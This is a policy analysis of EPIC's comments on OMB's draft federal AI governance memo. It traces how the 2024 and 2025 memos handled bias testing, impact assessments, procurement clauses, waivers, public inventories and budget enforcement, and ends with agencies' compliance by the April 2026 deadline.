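EPIC wanted an even stricter rule for sensitive data. Agencies could use data on protected characteristics (such as race, sex, national origin or age) or any personal data about children only when "strictly necessary" for a lawful purpose meant to benefit the people concerned. EPIC pointed to hiring software and criminal risk scores that can produce racially unequal results. It also warned that postcodes and surnames can stand in for race.

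That warning shows why the strict rule could work against another of EPIC's aims. A system may still discriminate through postcodes after an agency removes race from its data, and the agency needs some information about race to find out. EPIC could reasonably answer that a bias test is strictly necessary and benefits the groups concerned, but cautious officials might still read the rule as a reason not to collect the data and so never run the test.

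Some commenters on OMB's draft feared that agencies would struggle to get the demographic data needed for bias tests, while others opposed collecting more of it, citing data minimisation. In 2024 OMB told agencies to focus on data they already had "ready access" to. This avoided a large new collection of sensitive records but meant weaker tests in agencies that held little demographic data.

### What else the assessment would record

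EPIC proposed eight further items for the impact assessment. An agency would have to record:

- the system's inputs and logic;
- the types of data it generated;
- the methods and results of regular validation studies;
- any later uses of its outputs beyond the intended purpose;
- the agency's policies for managing the data;
- any environmental impact analysis;
- the procedures for human review;
- the results of any analysis of risks and benefits.

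Some of this repeated the draft, which already required agencies to test systems and compare benefits with risks. The entry on later uses was probably the most valuable. An agency could create a fraud score to select claims for a closer look, and another office could later use it to help decide whom to investigate. The original assessment would not have covered that second use. OMB required a new review after significant changes in how an agency used a system, but did not require the agency to record where the outputs went.

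In 2024, OMB expanded the assessment to include how data was collected and prepared and how well it represented the people affected. OMB covered the environment in its advice on buying AI rather than in the assessment, saying that agencies should consider the carbon emissions and resource use of the data centres behind computationally intensive services. The 2025 procurement recommendations omit that advice, although OMB did tell agencies to aim for models that need less computing power.

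### Retiring systems that fail

The draft required an agency to stop using AI when the AI's risks exceeded "an acceptable level" and the agency could not practicably reduce them. Each agency decided what was acceptable. EPIC wanted OMB to set a minimum acceptable level for all federal AI, have independent reviewers look for systems that agencies should retire, and keep a "blacklist" of retired systems for other agencies to consult.

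The shared list is the most practical of these requests. If one department abandons a fraud detector because it flags too many innocent people, the vendor has no reason to mention this when it approaches the next department. But the list would need to include the reason each system failed, because a product can do badly at one task and well at another. OMB made a similar point when it refused to build the practices into the government's security approval scheme for cloud software. It noted that a text summariser needs very different testing for news articles than for veterans' benefit applications.

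The same point is also a reason not to set a single minimum level. An error rate that is harmless in sorting routine mail could be unacceptable in a decision to detain someone. OMB could have set separate levels for particular uses, but EPIC did not propose any figures or say how OMB should choose them.

EPIC supported its argument with examples of "model disgorgement", in which a developer deletes a model, often because it obtained the training data improperly. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered this in several cases. Disgorgement is a remedy for a developer's misconduct, though, and an agency can stop using a bad product without having the model deleted.

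OMB adopted none of the three requests and did not discuss them in its response. In 2024, it slightly changed the stopping rule to require an agency to stop if its countermeasures did not "sufficiently reduce risk". An agency could no longer keep a dangerous system just because a practicable measure was still available. OMB also assigned a council of agency officials to share lessons, including on AI incidents that may have harmed people. This could have spread some of the same information as EPIC's list, but less reliably. Under the 2025 memo, agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs below "an appropriate level", but each agency still decides what that level is.

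### Contract terms

Agencies buy much of their AI, so they can carry out many of the practices only if the vendor cooperates. EPIC thought the draft overlooked how often vendors have more bargaining power than agencies. Drawing on its earlier review of 621 government contracts, EPIC asked OMB to give agencies sample clauses.

The first set of clauses would stop vendors from reusing an agency's data, or inferences drawn from it, for other products. OMB's draft already partly covered this by recommending that agencies keep sufficient rights to their data and consider barring vendors from using federal information to improve commercial products without permission. OMB kept that advice in 2024 and 2025. EPIC also cautioned that agencies should not use contracts to obtain data they had no right to collect directly. In the fraud example, the agency would have to ask whether it could lawfully have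 gathered the shopping records itself.

EPIC also wanted vendors to describe a system's abilities, data needs and limits when they bid, so that officials could judge whether they needed AI at all. It wanted audits during the contract as well. It offered Michigan's clause on depositing source code with an outside agent as a model. The clause lets the agent check that the code is complete and matches the software in use, which helps if the vendor disappears. That check doesn't cover whether the software treats people fairly or decides their cases correctly, so it falls well short of the independent audit EPIC described.

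EPIC proposed that contracts include expiry clauses and a procedure for transferring ownership of the AI system to the agency when the contract ends. It had found no existing contract with such terms. Owning the system would free an agency from a vendor it could not otherwise afford to leave, but the agency would then need people who could run the system, and EPIC wrote that many agencies lacked the expertise even to negotiate the purchase.

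Commenters who worried about protecting companies' trade secrets also favored sample clauses. OMB declined to provide them, saying that the memo made recommendations on procurement and did not require specific contract language. This reason didn't fully address EPIC's request, because agencies would have been free to ignore sample clauses. OMB also said it had to address contracts separately under the Advancing American AI Act and the executive order, so it was partly postponing the issue.

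In the meantime, OMB expanded its advice to say that agencies should obtain information on a system's known limitations and the origin of its data, and require enough monitoring after the purchase. The separate action came later in 2024 as procurement memo M-24-18. OMB replaced that too in April 2025, as Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* reported. The new procurement memo is M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

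In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia of OMB's Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." EPIC, by contrast, had seen agencies buy too readily on terms that suited the vendor. A purchase can have both problems, taking a long time and still ending in a bad contract.

In its 2025 memo on AI use, OMB kept its advice on data rights, competition and monitoring after purchase. It also kept the draft's advice that agencies should use their contracts to avoid vendor lock-in, which is the closest to EPIC's request on ownership. Staff at the Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggled to reconcile AI guidance with ordinary procurement rules, particularly in deciding when to do an impact assessment. EPIC's proposal for disclosure at the bidding stage would have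 settled part of that question by giving officials some of the necessary facts before they signed a contract.

### Language that promotes AI

EPIC proposed new wording for several passages that encouraged agencies to adopt AI. The draft made Chief AI Officers responsible for "identifying and removing barriers to the responsible use of AI". EPIC wanted them instead to identify and institute "the requisite oversight necessary to achieve truly responsible use". OMB's 2024 memo gave the officers a new duty of "instituting the requisite governance and oversight processes" to achieve compliance and enable responsible use.

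The close resemblance suggests, but does not prove, that OMB's staff borrowed from EPIC. OMB added the new duty but still required the officers to remove barriers and advocate the benefits of AI to the public.

A change to the impact assessment had more practical effect. If an agency could not measure the expected benefit, the draft required it to show that AI was "a good fit" for the task. In 2024, OMB required it to show that AI was "better suited" than alternative strategies. Some commenters had wanted agencies to compare AI with other options, and EPIC's complaint was essentially the same. But an agency that could measure a benefit, such as a shorter waiting time, did not have to make the comparison, even if hiring two more clerks would have shortened the wait just as much.

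In 2025, OMB extended a comparison requirement to all high-impact AI, but agencies only have to compare the AI with their "existing" processes. They must now show what the AI would improve, but need not consider whether a simpler change would do the same.

OMB also rewrote the passage on generative AI that EPIC had wanted it to delete. In the draft and the 2024 memo, OMB said agencies should look for beneficial uses of the technology and set up safeguards. In the 2025 memo, it dropped the instruction to look for uses and told agencies to write a policy on acceptable use, again with safeguards. That brought the passage closer to what EPIC wanted, even though the new administration was keener on AI adoption than the previous one. The omission probably makes little difference, though, because OMB urges agencies to use more AI in the rest of the memo.

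## Waivers, public disclosure and enforcement

An agency that could not carry out a minimum practice in time, or had a reason not to, could ask for an extension or grant itself a waiver. EPIC expected agencies to use waivers too freely, so it recommended requiring agencies to disclose more and having OMB use its power over their budgets.

### Extensions and waivers in the draft

Under the draft, an agency that needed more time could ask OMB for an extension by 1 August 2024. It had to explain why a particular use of AI could not feasibly comply by that date, how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and how it would eventually carry out every practice.

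A waiver removed a practice altogether, and the agency did not need OMB's permission. The Chief AI Officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, could waive one or more practices for a specific system. The officer first had to assess that system's risks and decide in writing that carrying out the practice would do one of two things:

- increase risks to safety or rights overall;
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

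The first ground is fairly narrow, because the officer has to argue that a safeguard would do more harm than good. The second is much looser, because most agencies can describe their main work as critical and the officer decides how much delay is unacceptable.

A waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, unless the officer revoked it. The officer had to reconsider it if the conditions of use changed significantly. The agency had to send OMB the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence within 30 days of granting it. One waiver could cover a group of closely related systems if their risks were substantially identical.

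Under the draft rules, an agency could decide on its own never to comply with a given practice, even though it needed OMB's agreement to comply a few months late.

### What EPIC asked for

EPIC feared that waivers would be generous. It asked that agencies list their requests for waivers and extensions in their AI use case inventories, with an explanation. It also wanted OMB to prioritize reviewing waivers and agencies' decisions that a system fell outside the regulated categories. It did not propose stricter grounds for waivers or a time limit on them.

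OMB had already said in the draft that the inventories would list extensions and waivers granted, starting in 2024, so EPIC's request about inventories would have changed less than it seems to. It would have added the reasons and any requests that were refused.

The request for priority review was more important, because a report to OMB has little effect if nobody reads it. EPIC cited a 2006 law review article by Bagley and Revesz for the claim that OMB had historically scrutinised agencies less when they deregulated than when they regulated. A waiver is a small act of deregulation inside the agency, so OMB might neglect waivers too. The analogy is reasonable, though reviewing rules for the public differs from checking an agency's own software.

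Other commenters went further, proposing periodic reviews, time limits and the complete elimination of waivers, according to OMB's response. OMB chose yearly certification and public summaries instead. It kept both grounds for waivers, and has kept them since. The table shows what changed across the texts of the draft, the 2024 memo and the 2025 memo.

| | Draft | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|---|
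| Length of a waiver | As long as the agency uses the AI | No fixed limit, but yearly certification | Same as 2024 |
| May the Chief AI Officer delegate the decision? | Not addressed | No | No |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days of granting | Within 30 days of granting or revoking | Same as 2024 |
| Public disclosure | Through the inventory | A summary of each waiver and its justification | Same as 2024 |
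| Extensions | For a "limited and defined" period | Up to one year, with no renewal | No procedure for them |
| Pilots | Encouraged for final testing, with safeguards | Same as draft | Exempt from the practices, on conditions |

### One waiver under the three texts

Suppose a disaster relief agency has a model that reads applications for emergency housing money and recommends which to refuse. Caseworkers nearly always follow its recommendations, so all three texts would regulate it. A hurricane arrives before the agency has tested the model in real conditions, which would take two months. The Chief AI Officer concludes that waiting would delay thousands of payments, and waives the test on the second ground.

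Under the draft, the officer reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and the agency starts using the model. The waiver does not expire when the emergency ends. The end of the emergency is arguably a significant change that requires the officer to reconsider the waiver, but the officer also decides whether it counts as one. The agency could keep using the untested model in later hurricane seasons.

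The 2024 memo makes such a waiver harder to defend. The agency has to certify each year that the waiver is still valid, which would be difficult if the storm passed ten months ago and the test takes two months. It also has to publish a summary of the waiver with its reasons, unless the law or government policy prevents this, so a refused applicant's lawyer could find out that nobody had tested the model. But OMB still does not have to approve the waiver, and the officer can certify it again every year.

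The waiver rules in the 2025 memo are almost identical, but the agency can now call the project a pilot instead. It might, for example, use the model in two counties for three months. Neither of the grounds for a waiver has to apply. The agency must keep a central record of the Chief AI Officer's certification, let applicants opt in and out "when possible", and follow the minimum practices "where practicable". OMB does not limit how many people a pilot can cover or how many months it can last, and the rules on reporting and publishing waivers do not mention pilots.

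A small trial is a sensible way to find a model's faults before it affects the whole country. Exempting the trial from safeguards makes less sense when the model helps decide real claims, because a family wrongly refused money in one of the two counties is harmed just as much as it would be in a national program.

The agency could also decide that the recommendation is not a principal basis for refusing anyone. That decision no longer has to involve the Chief AI Officer, and the agency reports it to OMB only if asked. A waiver still requires a decision by the Chief AI Officer and a report to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must publish summaries of both kinds of decision, but an agency that wants to avoid the required practices now has more reason to reclassify a system than to waive the practices.

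### What the inventories would show

EPIC had reviewed the inventories that agencies published under President Trump's 2020 order and found them poor. The Department of Health and Human Services gave only the name of each use, the office responsible and a summary of up to 200 words. The Department of Energy's inventory had many blank entries. Readers could not learn from either inventory whether anyone had tested a system.

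EPIC proposed that each inventory contain at least six kinds of information:

1. whether the agency had decided that a system was safety-impacting or rights-impacting;
2. requests for extensions and waivers, with the reasons;
3. the AI impact assessments, with their methods and results;
4. records of how the agency developed or bought the system, including the vendors, the final contracts and any testing before use;
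5. the procedures for continuing tests, and the results;
6. reports on errors, biases and other documented harms, with the agency's plan to fix them.

EPIC suggested looking to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, as an example for the incident reports. A report would describe what happened, analyse the facts, evaluate the likely root causes and set out a remedy. These reports were the most useful item on the list because they would show how a system failed on a case nobody had planned for, while tests cover only the cases somebody chose. Their weakness is that the agency would be investigating itself, which the Safety Board does not do.

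EPIC also drafted replacement wording for the memo. The proposed text named test results, incident reports, vendors and contracts, but left out the impact assessments, which were the third item on EPIC's list.

Some commenters wanted less disclosure, telling OMB that publishing inventories, compliance plans and strategies could help people attack government systems. OMB replied that the law required it to have compliance plans published, and that agencies already had procedures for withholding sensitive material.

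OMB also refused to make the inventories "stricter and less flexible". It pointed to existing limits on publishing classified and law enforcement information, personal data and deliberative materials, and said that new requirements could create conflict or confusion. The limit on deliberative materials is a problem for EPIC's proposal, because an agency writes an impact assessment while it is still deciding whether to use a system.

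But EPIC had asked for publication only "to the extent possible under existing laws", which already allowed for those limits. Agencies also send their inventories to OMB before posting a public version, so OMB could have collected the contracts and test results for its own use and let agencies remove what they could not publish. OMB's reasons why the public might not see a document did not explain why OMB should not see it.

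The 2024 memo required agencies to identify which of their listed uses were safety-impacting or rights-impacting, and to report the risks and how they were managing them. Its passage on inventories no longer mentioned extensions, and the new public summaries covered only waivers and decisions to exclude a system. The memo therefore required less disclosure about extensions than the draft had, although OMB could still ask for more in its yearly instructions.

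OMB added one form of disclosure that EPIC had not requested. The Defense Department does not have to list its AI uses individually, and the draft had it send OMB totals instead. In 2024, OMB told agencies to publish such totals, including how many of the unlisted uses affected rights or safety and whether they complied with the practices. The 2025 memo's passage on inventories does not include this requirement. It keeps the yearly inventory, leaves the details to OMB's instructions and encourages agencies to update the public version more often.

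### Tying budgets to compliance

EPIC doubted that disclosure would be enough. It argued that the practices take time and money, so many agencies would have a strong incentive to underreport their AI uses and neglect testing. Its main enforcement proposal was for OMB to make its approval of agency budgets and its funding recommendations depend on compliance with the memo.

OMB has power over agencies because it decides which agency budget requests go into the budget the president proposes to Congress. EPIC wanted OMB to include a request only if the agency complied with the rules. It also wanted agencies to prove that they spent money meant for AI risk management only on that purpose. The draft only told agency heads to "consider" the resources they needed and to provide or request them through the budget process.

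The penalty is so large that officials might not believe OMB would impose it. If OMB left out a relief agency's whole funding request because of a missing impact assessment, people waiting for relief might suffer more than the officials who had neglected the paperwork, and the agency would have less money to fix the problem. Congress could also fund the agency anyway. A narrower rule, under which OMB withheld only the money for the non-compliant system, would have been easier to use and therefore more credible. EPIC's wording allowed for such a rule but did not specify one.

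OMB answered that it had several ways of overseeing agencies and did not think it "necessary or appropriate to precommit" to these consequences, particularly when the relevant statutes and executive orders did not specify them. OMB did not say that it lacked the power to impose them, so it could still raise an agency's failures during the next budget process. Budget offices normally want that freedom, but it means that an official deciding whether to pay for testing faces no specific penalty for skipping it.

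OMB did keep some weaker enforcement tools. Agencies had to document how they carried out the practices and be ready to report this in the inventory, periodic reviews or whenever OMB asked. They also had to use existing controls where possible, such as the security approval a system needs before it can operate. That approval may be the most practical tool, because an agency official can refuse it before anyone uses the system.

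### The precedent of privacy impact assessments

EPIC based its case for enforcement on its claim that the FBI, the Census Bureau and the Postal Service had failed to produce or publish privacy impact assessments. It cited court decisions from 2014, 2019 and 2022.

Those dates suggest that the problem lasted, at agencies that could hardly have been unaware of the law. EPIC brought and chose the three cases itself, so they do not show how often agencies skip the assessments, but it needed to show only that a legal duty may not be enough to make agencies do them.

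EPIC had suggested adding AI questions to these assessments in an August 2023 memorandum. OMB could add them without waiting for Congress, and officials would complete one assessment instead of two overlapping ones. The assessment would also be required by statute, which a new president cannot revoke, although a later OMB could remove the AI questions.

EPIC's plan to put AI safeguards into privacy impact assessments has two weaknesses. The assessments cover only identifiable information, so they would miss a model that controls a dam or inspects industrial equipment. EPIC had also shown that agencies were neglecting the assessments. Merging the forms might make compliance easier, but OMB would still have to check that agencies completed them.

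OMB's 2025 memo keeps AI impact assessments and privacy impact assessments separate, but says the AI assessment should refer to the privacy assessment where relevant, and to any waivers. A reviewer reading the AI assessment may therefore notice if the privacy assessment is missing.

### Deadlines and what agencies did

The first major deadline under the 2024 memo was 1 December 2024. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* reported that agencies expecting to miss it had to request an extension by mid-October, a few weeks after their first compliance plans were due. An extension could last until December 2025.

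OMB replaced that memo in April 2025, before any extension had run its full course. The 2025 memo gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had carried out the new practices or else safely stop using the system. An agency that had obtained a one-year extension in 2024 could have kept using a system until then without completing either set of practices. That deadline was 20 months after the date in the original draft.

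FedScoop found that most of the plans agencies published in 2025 adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI and put Chief AI Officers in charge of tracking it. The plans differed in how elaborately they classified systems and how closely they followed the risk practices. The agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., mentioned funding and staffing as pressures, though not only on its AI work. This gives some support to EPIC's argument that the rules needed funding.

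The National Archives' plan was stricter on waivers than EPIC had feared. It allowed the agency's Chief AI Officer to grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. But the National Archives mainly keeps records, and its promise about future conduct is little evidence of how a law enforcement or benefits agency would behave.

After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Some had finished, including the Departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others still had requirements to complete or had reclassified some of their uses. A few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

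These answers support EPIC's prediction that agencies would be tempted to cut corners, but they do not show that agencies generally ignored the rules. Agencies had known since 2023 that rules of this kind were coming and had a full year to meet this version, yet several were late. OMB had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, so any such system still running after 3 April was breaking the rule, even if only a few steps remained. But Veterans Affairs and Labor, whose decisions matter a great deal to individuals, both reported that they had met the requirements.

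The reclassified uses are harder to judge. An agency may have labelled a system high-impact out of caution and then found that its output was not a principal basis for any decision. Or it may have found the practices too much work and looked for a way to avoid them. Both cases would look the same in a list, so someone outside the programme has to read the agency's reasoning to tell them apart. This is why EPIC wanted OMB to give these decisions priority. So far, there is much less evidence to support the fear of generous waivers than the fear of narrow classification.

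The rules themselves were still weak on privacy. Eight days before the deadline, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report concluded that OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address all the major privacy risks and challenges of using AI, and recommended that OMB give agencies more direction.

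A panel of experts convened by GAO identified ten privacy challenges, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. The experts warned that AI may reveal sensitive information from raw data sets. This supports EPIC's view in 2023 that the memo needed more on privacy, though a gap in OMB's guidance differs from an agency's refusal to write a legally required assessment. GAO also noted that agencies do not always have the tools and resources to protect privacy when they use AI. More guidance from OMB would not by itself provide them.
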